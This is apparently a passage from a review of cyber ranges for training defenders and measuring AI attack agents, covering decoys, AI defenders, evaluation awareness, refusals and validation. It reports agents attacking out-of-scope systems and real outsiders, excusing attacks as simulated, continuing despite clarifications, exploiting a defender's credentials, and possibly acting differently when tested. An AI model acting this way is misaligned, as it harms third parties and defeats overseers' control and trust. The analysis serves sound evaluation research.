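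Evaluators could extend the comparison that Jiang and colleagues made by putting the same attack chains into networks of four sizes and running each with three levels of help. One group of agents would get no hints, a second only the name of the next machine, and a third full hints. The difference in results between the first two groups would show how much a storyline helps, which nobody has yet measured. The time limit should be long enough that it rarely ends an attempt, and the evaluators should record how many steps agents spent on each decoy.

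They would also need to choose chains that agents complete about half the time in the smallest network without hints. With no hints, the four models in the study by Jiang and colleagues completed at most 15% of the ranges overall, which leaves little room to observe a further drop. To detect a drop from 50% to 40% reliably, an evaluator needs about 385 independent attempts in each condition, or 4,620 per model for twelve conditions. That is a lot of attempts, but feasible, since Jiang and colleagues recorded 5,541 complete attempts for a collection of their own, and their software takes about 16 minutes to set up and check a candidate network. Using the same chains in every condition should reduce the number needed.

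Success rates might stop changing beyond a certain number of decoys. If they were the same at 50 decoys as at 150, designers could use the smaller network. The ranking of models could also change with the number of decoys, because an agent that is very good at breaking into machines but careless about choosing them would lead in small networks and fall behind in large ones. In that case, testing with a single number of decoys would give a misleading ranking, and evaluators should publish results at several.

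Mai and colleagues offer a model for the second piece of work. They limited their machines to seven harmless services after scanning the internet and finding that the vast majority of typical home systems run seven or fewer. Home systems are a poor guide to company servers, but the approach is sound. Security firms that test companies with permission keep records of what they tried, which could show what share of an experienced tester's effort goes into machines that don't advance the attack. Evaluators could then have testers of similar experience attempt the range, and add or remove decoys until the share is about the same. Ranges modeled on a small law firm and a hospital would probably need different numbers of decoys.

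None of this would settle how much usable content to put on the machines. The background machines that Jiang and colleagues add take no part in the attack, so they can slow an agent down but can't give it a clue. Ghanem warned that it is very hard to generate a coherent story automatically, so somebody would probably have to write the wikis and emails by hand, but a handful of ranges would be enough for a first test. Evaluators could leave the login details in the wiki for one group of agents and put them in the prompt for another. If only the second group finished the chain, the first group's obstacle was getting the login details from the wiki.

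## Simulated users, defenders and the cost of being noticed

On a working network, employees log in, open files and send email all day, and in many companies a security team watches that activity for signs of an intruder. Designers of training ranges often simulate the employees, because the trainees act as the security team and need activity to watch. An AI attacker's result depends much less on simulated employees, but it can change completely if the range has no security team.

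### Why training ranges imitate employees

The simplest user emulation sends artificial messages between machines, with realistic sizes and intervals between them. GHOSTS, a framework for simulating users, instead gives each simulated employee a role and goals, which the employee pursues by operating real software. According to *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026), this makes the traffic authentic down to its timing and headers, because real applications produce it.

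In the small office described earlier, new analysts have to notice an administrator's login from the web server. That is easy if it is the only login in the records, but if fifty simulated employees and an administrator have been logging in since Monday, the analysts need to know which machines the administrator normally uses. SimSpace makes this argument for its own ranges, adding that real intruders often hide in routine traffic. It also calls itself the only platform that offers user emulation, although Hürten and colleagues built a range with their own version, based partly on GHOSTS.

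Detection tools need realistic background activity too. Hürten and colleagues imitated an office with five employees and two machines already under an intruder's control. They recorded its traffic four times with different settings and fitted a detector to each recording. They scored the detectors from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missed attacks or false alarms. The detectors scored 0.85 to 0.88 where the intruder caused about 9% of the traffic, which is unrealistically high, and 0.74 to 0.78 where the intruder caused 1% to 1.5%.

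A detector's performance could also collapse on a different mix of traffic. In one recording, about 216,000 of the 238,000 exchanges were harmless failures, caused by employees' browsers repeatedly looking up an outside address that the office's own server couldn't find. A range with the wrong background traffic can therefore make a detection tool look much better or worse than it would be in a customer's office.

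### What employees leave for an attacker

Most of this simulated user activity stops mattering when an AI agent attacks the same range and nobody is monitoring it. A simulated accountant who opens spreadsheets all day doesn't make the database harder to reach, and the agent gains nothing by blending in with other users.

The exceptions are the traces that employees leave behind. If an administrator stays logged in to the file server, an intruder who controls that machine may be able to take over the open session. People also save passwords in browsers and type them into commands that end up in a log. In one of the commercial exercises that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, the agent found an administrator's password in the monitoring system's record of commands from a workstation. Designers can plant most such traces by hand without simulating a working day. An open session is harder to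 fake because some program has to keep it open.

Employees also make mistakes. In another of these exercises, the agent sent 21 emails containing code that would run when opened. The attempt failed, partly because there was no user to open them. Simulated users could do so, but the designers would have to decide how often those users are fooled, and that choice would largely determine the result. If each email had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of the 21 would succeed would be 19%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be 66%.

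### When the trainees go home

An exercise for defenders scripts the attack and leaves the defence to the trainees. A company that reuses the exercise to test an attacking agent replaces the script with the agent, but may not think to replace the trainees. In the small office, the login from the web server still raises an alert within seconds, but nobody reads it, so the agent can go on scanning machines and guessing passwords all night. If the company then reported that the agent had beaten a fully monitored network, the claim would be true but misleading.

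The trainees' equipment can help the attacker. In the technology company exercise, the monitoring software still had its factory passwords. The agent that faced no defenders logged in to it and used it to run commands on the machines the software was supposed to protect. The server behind the alert screen is useful to an attacker because it may have access to every machine it monitors.

Ranges built to measure agents have had the same gap. AISI acknowledged that "The Last Ones" had no defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The missing penalty is a separate problem, because an agent that loses nothing by triggering alarms has no reason to avoid detection, and the test can't show whether it could.

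AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response, and endpoint detection, which is software on each machine that looks for suspicious behaviour. In May, Help Net Security quoted AISI as saying that its evidence still did not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

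### What AISI has tested since

"Zero Energy", the range that two GPT-6 models completed, implements part of this plan. It encrypts or signs its internal traffic, has a separate workstation for administrators and runs automated endpoint protection. But it had no security team, and no person or AI responded to incidents, according to Help Net Security. Haigh, of the National Cyber Security Centre, therefore said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

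Mathur quotes AISI's remark that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any team that was watching. The two models might differ a good deal in their ability to outpace defenders. Suppose a company's security staff work from nine to six, and an attack begins as they leave. At its median speed on "Zero Energy", GPT-6.2 Astra would reach its goal at about 9:24 the next morning. GPT-6 Astra would not finish until after noon on the day after that, so the staff would have a whole working day to notice the attack.

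AISI has also tested agents on a network with its normal defences, although it did not build that network as a range. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI engineers ran agents on a copy of the institute's research platform that had the same detection systems as the live one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a five-step route for less than £150 in tokens.

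A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the agents did. A more advanced one flagged some of their actions, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. Whether an agent is detected can therefore depend on which alerting system the network uses. The exercise did not test whether anyone could have stopped the agents in time.

*AgentCyberRange* has live defences on some of its networks, including honeypots (fake services that no employee has a reason to touch) and antivirus software that deletes attack tools. On selected networks, an AI defender reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. The attacking agents often rewrote a deleted tool and carried on, but they also kept triggering the honeypots. The published results don't compare the same network with and without these defences, so it is unclear how much the defences hindered the agents.

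### The same networks with and without AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made that comparison in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. In every defended run, the attacking agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The defender ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller Alias Robotics model that customers can run on their own hardware. The defender read logs and network traffic, and could add firewall rules, stop programs, change passwords or isolate a machine.

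The first experiments used MHBench, an open-source set of practice networks with 2 to 30 machines. Each session lasted 60 minutes. Without a defender, the agent captured 67 of the 164 flags on eight networks, including every flag on the four smaller ones. The researchers then tested three ways of placing defenders on two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30.

| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines |
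|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, on a single important machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe flag capture as falling from 100% to 0% on both networks. That is right for the small network, but on the large one the agent captured only 67% of the flags even without a defender. Their score for the defenders has a similar problem, because it counts every flag the attacker did not capture, including the ten it missed when there was no defender. One defender on a database machine that the attacker never reached scored 33%, even though the attacker captured as many flags as before.

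A defender on one machine achieved little because the networks contained several copies of the same vulnerable machine. On the small network, the attacker switched to a second web server with the same flaw. On the large network, the defended web server was one of ten.

The defenders that covered every machine won because they finished their first round of protection within 3 to 15 minutes, while an attacker facing no defender needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag. On the large network, a separate Opus 4.6 defender on each machine cost $63 per session, while a single defender controlling all the machines cost $1.31.

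However, on the large network these defenders won by blocking connections to every server. A company that did this would stop its own business along with the attack. The defenders faced no penalty for the shutdown because nobody on the network had any work to do. Simulated employees would be valuable here even if the attacker never noticed them. If they kept placing orders and opening files, evaluators could count the tasks that failed and treat a defender that stopped the company's work as having lost.

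### Defenders on the commercial exercises

The researchers also added defenders to the two exercises from CYBER RANGES. The defender received a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring system, and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

| Exercise | Defender | Machines the attacker controlled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None, first session | 6 of 13 | 5 h 04 min |
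| Technology company | None, second session | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 09 min |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | None, first session | 3 of 15 | 4 h 10 min |
| Two organisations | None, all sessions | 16 of 15 | about 48 h |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

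Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the Opus 4.6 defender cut the number of machines lost on the technology company's network by 45%, from 11 to 6. The 11 comes from the attacker's better of two undefended sessions. The other also ended at six, though workstation crashes had limited it. The attacker's longer time is better evidence that the defender slowed it down.

The defender still lost because it changed every employee's password but left the default passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the defender's commands. The attacker read the new administrator password in those records and took control of all the company's Windows accounts.

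In the exercise with two organisations, attackers gained 16 machines in about 48 hours without defenders and none in defended sessions of less than seven hours. The first undefended session, in which attackers gained only three machines in about four hours, is a fairer comparison.

The two defenders there also got the same result in different ways. The Opus 4.6 defender put 17 rules on the organisations' firewalls, noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that attacker's failure mainly to existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The network might therefore have held out for several hours with no defender.

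Each result with a defender present on these exercises comes from one session. Zero successes in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0% to 97.5% (the exact 95% interval), and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defenders vary enough between runs to need repeated tests. They declare no competing interests, although their employers sell alias2-mini and the exercises and would both gain if customers decided that ranges need AI defenders. They do report results that reflect badly on the product, including a session in which alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine.

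Adding a defender also gave the attacker new shortcuts. During development, the two agents shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions and found administrator passwords in them. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. They also had to tell the attacker that the defender's machine and the range's infrastructure were out of bounds, because it had attacked both when it was blocked from its intended targets.

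### How strong the defender should be

Few real security teams have the advantages of these defenders, who held every password, could act without anyone's approval, and knew an attack would begin in half an hour. An outside company often does the monitoring, and its analysts see alerts from many customers and may need a manager's permission to disconnect a server. An attack's failure against these defenders is therefore weak evidence that it would fail at most companies.

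The attacker was also unusually easy to notice. It was told to work slowly and quietly but guessed thousands of passwords, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect intruders. The Opus 4.6 defender of the two organisations had 4,157 alerts to work with in the first 32 minutes. An analyst who looked at only one alert in a thousand, picked at random, would still have a 98% chance of seeing at least one of them. If an attacker caused 20 alerts, the chance would be 2%.

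The case for including a defender anyway is that leaving it out amounts to setting its strength to zero. That is a fair model of a small firm where nobody watches the network, but it overstates what an attacker could do against a bank with staff on duty all night. A run against a strong defender errs in the opposite direction, so publishing both results is more informative than publishing either alone. Evaluators would still need to add defenders of intermediate strength, because most organisations fall between these extremes.

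Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also favour AI defenders because, they argue, attackers and defenders will improve together as models do, so the range will never become too easy. This is useful in a contest, but it makes attackers' progress hard to measure. A much stronger attacker next year may score no higher against next year's defender, even though companies with this year's defences are in more danger. To track what attackers can do, evaluators need to keep the defender the same from one model to the next.

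Commercial products make it difficult to reproduce a defence. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, report that leading endpoint products now contain AI components that act on their own, alongside and increasingly in place of the rules a customer sets. They describe such a product as a black box that makes vendor-specific decisions. Evaluators who install one can save their settings but may still not get the same defence next time. A defender that runs on a fixed version of an open model would be easier to reproduce, though less like what companies use.

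To choose the right strength for the defender, evaluators need to know how long real security teams take to notice an intruder and then to act. Security firms' records could supply these figures, as they could for the number of decoys. Evaluators could then adjust how quickly the defender reads alerts, which ones it sees and what it may do without approval, until it catches human testers about as often and as quickly as real teams do. At any strength, the defender would have to let the simulated employees keep working.

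Evaluators can estimate whether a defensive team would have stopped an agent by recording when each alert occurs in undefended runs, which take less work to stage. Suppose an agent sets off its first serious alert after two hours and reaches its goal after 15. A team that responds within four hours of the alert would have stopped it, but a team that takes a day would not. This calculation can't show how the agent would have adapted to being shut out, so evaluators would still need some runs with a live defender.

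They would need many more than one run at each strength. If the attacker failed in all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, and 30 failures in 30 runs would lower that limit to 12%. If each run lasted 12 hours, as the longest defended session did, 30 runs at each of four strengths would take 1,440 hours of range time. Running several copies of the network at once would finish the runs sooner but would not lower the cost.

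## Whether the participant takes the setting to be real

Trainees on a cyber range know that no real customer will lose any data. Organisers still want them to feel some of the pressure of a real incident, because they expect people who are under stress and absorbed in an exercise to learn more from it and cope better at work. Psychological fidelity serves this purpose without deception, since trainees only have to play along. There is little evidence that involvement improves learning. In the randomised trial described earlier, students who used the redesigned software were more motivated than the other students but knew no more afterwards.

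When a range is used to measure an AI agent, whether the agent takes the setting to be real matters because it can change the result, not because the agent needs to feel pressure. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use, and one that believes the network belongs to a real company may refuse to attack it.

### How well models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from ordinary use. Each model read 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have developed naturally. Each record's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test. The probability that a model scored a random test record above a random ordinary one ranged from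 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of the three large US developers did better than its predecessors.

Some of this skill may be recognising a writing style. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in scores for ordinary records depended on which model had written them, and every judge scored records by Claude models as most like ordinary use. They only partly corrected for this. Their test records are also mostly short questions and answers, and their ordinary agent sessions are mostly coding, so the result is weak evidence about an agent in the middle of an intrusion.

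A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, summarised by Li and colleagues, reported a score of 0.95 on records of agents at work. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, measured both for AISI. They gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges and read the models' reasoning, the notes a model writes for itself before it acts. In 2% of attempts, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the challenge was a test of its conduct. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the challenge was for, it identified such a test in 45% of its answers.

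Developers' reports also show that the rate varies widely between models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card (a report published with a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of voiced suspicion rose from 20% to 80% as the model was developed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found suspicion in 19% of dangerous tasks that needed a single reply and in 6% of longer ones where the model saw the result of each action. The longer tasks are more like work on a range, but most of the suspicious cases came from one model.

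Of these studies, AISI's is the closest to a cyber range, but its challenges had no network. Another AI model made up the output of every command, and its mistakes could reveal the simulation. In 89% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. A range with real machines would remove the clue of mistakes in made-up output, because it actually runs the commands.

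### What recognition changes

Most of the tests in earlier sections measure what an agent can do. An agent that recognizes the setting as a test could score lower if it deliberately held back, or higher if it looked for a shortcut. The agents that looked up solutions to the Dante lab could do so only because it was a well-known practice network.

Recognizing that a setting is an exercise can also make an agent more persistent. When AISI asked Mythos 5 about a target outside its task, the model sometimes argued that the target must belong to the exercise because an exercise has to be solvable. An intruder in a real company can't assume that a solution exists and might give up sooner. Some of this is acceptable in a test of ability, since evaluators usually want to see an agent's best effort, but the agent's persistence is then weaker evidence of how long it would keep trying outside the exercise.

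Tests of what an agent chooses to do are much more vulnerable to the agent suspecting that the setting isn't real. AISI used 100 challenges to measure whether a model would attack outsiders who had nothing to do with its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models might be better behaved, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

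Recognizing a simulation can also make an agent more likely to attack, because it may see no harm in attacking if it thinks nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 32% of the same challenges. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that the model sometimes justified an attack by saying that the target was simulated. Some of its evidence was wrong. In one case, it called a file's fingerprint fake for having 63 characters when it had 64. A stated belief like this may be an excuse for an attack that the model would have made anyway.

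The evidence from other kinds of test is similarly mixed. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not, but suspecting a test had no consistent effect on outcomes across models. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduces the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. In the reproduction, a model decided that its abilities were being tested and then tried methods outside the rules. None of these studies ran the same intrusion on a cyber range with and without signs of a test, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

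### How to count a refusal

Refusals are the opposite problem for anyone measuring ability. *AgentCyberRange* tells the agent at the start that it is in an isolated and fully authorised range, and later repeats that every action is authorised. Claude Opus 4.7 still refused, for safety reasons, to continue the 12 network attempts that the Fudan team left out of the model's score.

This choice could matter a great deal. Opus 4.7 scored 15.0% without hints, and each hint level had 24 attempts, three on each of the eight ranges. The 12 refusals are published only as a total across hint levels, so the table shows three possibilities. The table assumes that the refusals fell on ranges of average size and that a refused attempt scores zero.

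| Refusals among the 24 attempts without hints | Score if left out | Score if counted as failures | Rank among six models if counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 2nd |
| 4 | 15.0% | 15.0 × 20/24 = 12.5% | 3rd |
| 12 | 15.0% | 15.0 × 12/24 = 7.5% | 5th |

An agent can take over several machines before it refuses to go on, so scoring the attempt as zero may be too harsh. Leaving the attempt out discards whatever the agent had achieved.

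How to score refusals depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing an agent to test its own network should count refusals as failures, because they give it no result. An evaluator who wants to know what a criminal could do with the model has more reason to leave them out, because a criminal can try again. If the model refused half of all attempts independently, a criminal who tried three times would have an 87.5% chance of avoiding a refusal at least once. Publishing the score both ways, with the number of refusals at each hint level, would serve both readers.

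Evaluators can also prevent some refusals in advance. AISI ran its 100 challenges with the developers' cyber classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests) switched off, though the model itself could still refuse. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual safety behaviour. Testing these versions is a better way to find out what a model could do, but a worse way to predict what the released product will do.

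### Marks of a teaching exercise

Many of the clues that reveal a test are left over from teaching exercises. In one sample challenge that Souly and colleagues publish, the agent has to read a file called flag.txt, gets a script for checking its answer, and works on machines under the name range.lab. The researchers included these clues deliberately, to imitate a security test, but they would be a mistake on a range that is supposed to pass for a company.

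| Mark | Replacement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flag in a file or in the instructions | Check which machines the agent controls, or whether the data left the network | Low |
| Machine names and certificates that mention a range or lab | Names that fit the company | Low |
| Script for checking answers on the agent's machine | Checks run from outside the network | Low |
| Marker files that carry the range's name | Files with neutral names | Low |
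| Automatic reply when the agent asks a question | A person or a second model that plays the client | Moderate, and paid on every run |
| Lesson-like order, where each machine supplies exactly what the next one needs | Unused accounts, false leads and several partial routes | High |
| Machines with no past | Years of old files, mail and abandoned projects | High |

The easy replacements already exist. *AgentCyberRange* uses marker files, though names such as "range1_user_shell_marker" reduce the benefit somewhat, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used no flags in the CYBER RANGES exercises. The harder replacements are mostly the same changes that make the attacker's search realistic, so a designer who has already made them has also made the range somewhat harder to recognize.

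*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) shows that small clues can reveal a simulation. In early trials, some of the agents looking after the crew of a simulated habitat worked out that it was simulated. One recognised the simulation software from its sensor names and the way it reported data. The researchers gave the sensors realistic names, hid the reporting style and made the clock advance with every command. Across 672 later episodes, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in only three of the agents' reports, and in those three the agent did not claim to be in a simulation. But the agents wrote these reports for others to read and may have left out their suspicions, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that an agent believed the habitat was real.

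An evaluator could also remove the sentence that tells the agent it is in an authorised range. This is easy, but it would probably cause more refusals, and the agent would lose its clearest guidance on what it may attack. For a test of ability, it is usually better to keep the sentence and accept that the agent knows it is in a range.

### When agents attack real systems

Mistaking a real system for a simulated one is more dangerous than the reverse. Several developers reported in 2026 that agents under test had acted against real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases found among 141,006 test runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic said at the time that the models had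 attacked real organisations because they believed these were part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The three models had in fact taken different views:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one and the agent could reach it.
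- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a complete copy, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. When Anthropic reran the episode from different points, the model usually continued the attack.
- Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

All three therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise at least some of the time, but only two described them as simulated. It is much less clear whether that description caused the attacks. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model behaved much the same way until the evidence was unambiguous.

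AISI found the same pattern in its own July incident, in which Mythos 5 targeted a real volunteer software maintainer and called them a "persona". Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode with simulated responses and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, such as that the maintainer was a real person. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, although it usually said, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

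Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favoured whichever conclusion let it finish the task. That explanation fits the replays better than an honest mistake, which should have ended once the summary corrected it. But the replays were simulations, and a model that noticed this might have had a good reason to carry on. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, is reviewing both sets of incidents.

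The incidents also show a limit to realism as a safeguard. Mythos 5 took ordinary features of the internet as proof that the setting was staged. It pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real projects have, and to the date, because it did not expect the year to be 2026. In one answer it treated agreement between several websites about dates as the sign of a very good simulation. Anthropic noted in July that ranges commonly include realistic details, so looking realistic is not clear evidence that a target is real. More realistic ranges make real targets even harder to tell from simulated ones.

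Evaluators therefore can't rely on the agent to tell the range from the rest of the world. They have to block its connection to outside systems and check that the block works. Clear instructions also help. Souly and colleagues added a sentence to ten of their challenges saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. GPT-6 Astra's most serious attacks on outsiders occurred in 4 of 49 attempts with the sentence, down from 26 of 50 without it. This is a large improvement, but the rate is still too high for an agent with a working connection.

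In the original versions of those ten challenges, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of attempts. The software always sent the same automatic reply, telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of attempts the agent treated that as approval. In an exercise for people, such a request would have gone to the white team, whose members know which systems belong to the range and could have said no.

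## How results are checked against real networks and real jobs

A training range works if people do their jobs better afterwards, and a measurement range works if agents' results on it predict their results on real networks. Researchers have rarely checked either. Most studies of range training stop when the exercise ends, and the researchers who have tested agents on live networks have not yet run the same agents on ranges that copy those networks.

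### Four levels of evidence for training

Evaluators of workplace training often use Donald Kirkpatrick's 1959 model. *Training Evaluation in a Smart Farm using Kirkpatrick Model* (2023), a study of a farming course, describes the model's four levels as reaction, learning, behaviour and results. The table applies these levels to the analysts in the small office.

| Level | What evaluators measure | Example from the small office |
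|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants liked the training and found it useful | A questionnaire after the exercise |
| Learning | Whether participants know more or can do more | A test before and after the exercise |
| Behaviour | Whether participants work differently | How many suspicious logins analysts report correctly over the next few months |
| Results | Whether the organisation is better off | Fewer or less costly break-ins |

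Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) assumes that people who enjoy training remember more of it. But in the randomised trial described earlier, the more motivated students knew no more than the others.

Transfer, which belongs to the behaviour level, depends on support from colleagues and supervisors, according to *Useful Learning Experiences* (2026), a study of corporate training at Brazilian software companies. A good range can therefore appear to fail if, for example, analysts learn when to disconnect a server but their manager always refuses to let them. To separate the range's effect from the manager's, evaluators need to compare trained and untrained analysts in the same workplace.

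### How far studies of range training go

Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, studied the reactions of participants in CIDeX 2025, a three-day defence exercise in Singapore. Their software uses AI models to plan attacks. Each of six defending teams faced two attacks designed by people and one generated by the software, without knowing which was which. The human-designed attacks were much more elaborate and compromised 11 and 28 machines, compared with three or four for the generated ones.

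Participants nevertheless rated the two kinds almost identically for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. The average differences were less than 0.05 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out a difference of half a standard deviation or more. The researchers suggest that simpler attacks may be enough for training. This would save a lot of work, since experts had spent up to 30 person-months preparing the exercise's two attacks.

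But the learning score was participants' own rating of how much they had learned. They could rate two attacks as equally instructive even if one prepared them better. Only 75 of the 129 gave usable answers, and people who disliked the exercise may have been less likely to reply.

The bottling plant study reached the learning level because it tested knowledge before and after the exercise. According to Glas and colleagues, most earlier studies of how to design such exercises relied on anecdotal feedback. The platform built by Christou and colleagues automatically combines measurements of trainees' actions into a score for each unit and then for the whole course. These scores are more objective than a questionnaire, but they still measure only performance on the range.

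Le, who reviewed 151 works on research methods in enterprise security, rates the evidence that ranges and interactive exercises improve engagement and short-term performance as "moderate", meaning that studies agree but depend on their context or on a single site. Le rates the evidence for long-term effectiveness as "limited", because studies do not consistently measure lasting retention or changes in an organisation's behaviour. One person sorted the works and rated the evidence, but the ratings fit the individual studies. An evaluation of a range for shipping staff did cover retention and incident response, but Le classes the study as formative, meaning that it served to improve the training and not to test it.

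Tests of phishing training have gone further. Le describes a randomised field experiment by Lee and colleagues in which employees who received training during their ordinary work over several weeks became better at detecting and avoiding phishing emails than a control group. Organisations can measure this easily by sending staff a harmless fake email at any time and counting who falls for it. ATD's *Study Suggests That to Be Effective, Cybersecurity Training Needs to Occur at Regular Intervals* (2020) reports on a study of 409 employees who recognised the warning signs well just after training but were forgetting them six months later.

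A security operations centre (SOC) could borrow the method by placing harmless test alerts among its analysts' real ones. To find out whether realistic training helps, it could train half of its new analysts on a detailed copy of its network and half on a simplified exercise, then compare how they handled the test alerts three months later. If the groups did equally well, the simplified exercise would have been enough.

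The experiment would be feasible for a large SOC. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of alerts handled correctly, it would need about 93 independent alerts per group. Fifteen analysts per group could handle seven each, but the SOC would need more alerts if some analysts were consistently better than others. Because test alerts deceive staff, the SOC would need to get ethical approval and debrief them, as Le recommends for fake phishing emails.

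Most organisations probably can't evaluate training at the results level. Suppose one company in 20 has a serious break-in each year and better training would halve that rate. Researchers would have to follow about 900 companies with the training and 900 without it for a year to detect the difference reliably.

### Ten professionals and an agent on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of agents on a live network, a large university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. The professionals and agents all worked from the same kind of virtual machine, and the professionals also received an account with a student's permissions.

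The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that can investigate several machines at once. It ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used several models from three companies.

Each valid weakness earned points for its severity and its technical difficulty:

*score* = Σ (*TC* + *W*)

*W* is 8 for a critical weakness, 5 for high severity, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for information only. *TC* is the difficulty of detecting the weakness plus the difficulty of exploiting it. A participant who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining the full amount.

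| Participant | Reports | Valid | Score | Place out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1st |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2nd |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7th |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11th |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 13th |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | 14th |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15th |

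The better version of ARTEMIS placed above nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the score, since it would have come second if scored on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one stalled while surveying the network.

The scoring did not penalize invalid reports, so the agents' false findings are a bigger problem than their scores reflect. If each invalid report had lost three points, the better version of ARTEMIS would have dropped to third. Some false reports came from a simple mistake. ARTEMIS took a web server's reply for a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A company that uses an agent has to pay somebody to find such errors.

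Lin and colleagues highlight that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and the one that came second cost $59. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the research team member who watched the agents throughout or the university employee who monitored the network.

### What a benchmark failed to predict

Lin and colleagues also compared two agents, ARTEMIS and CyAgent, on a live university network and on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. With both agents running GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent on the network. On Cybench, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

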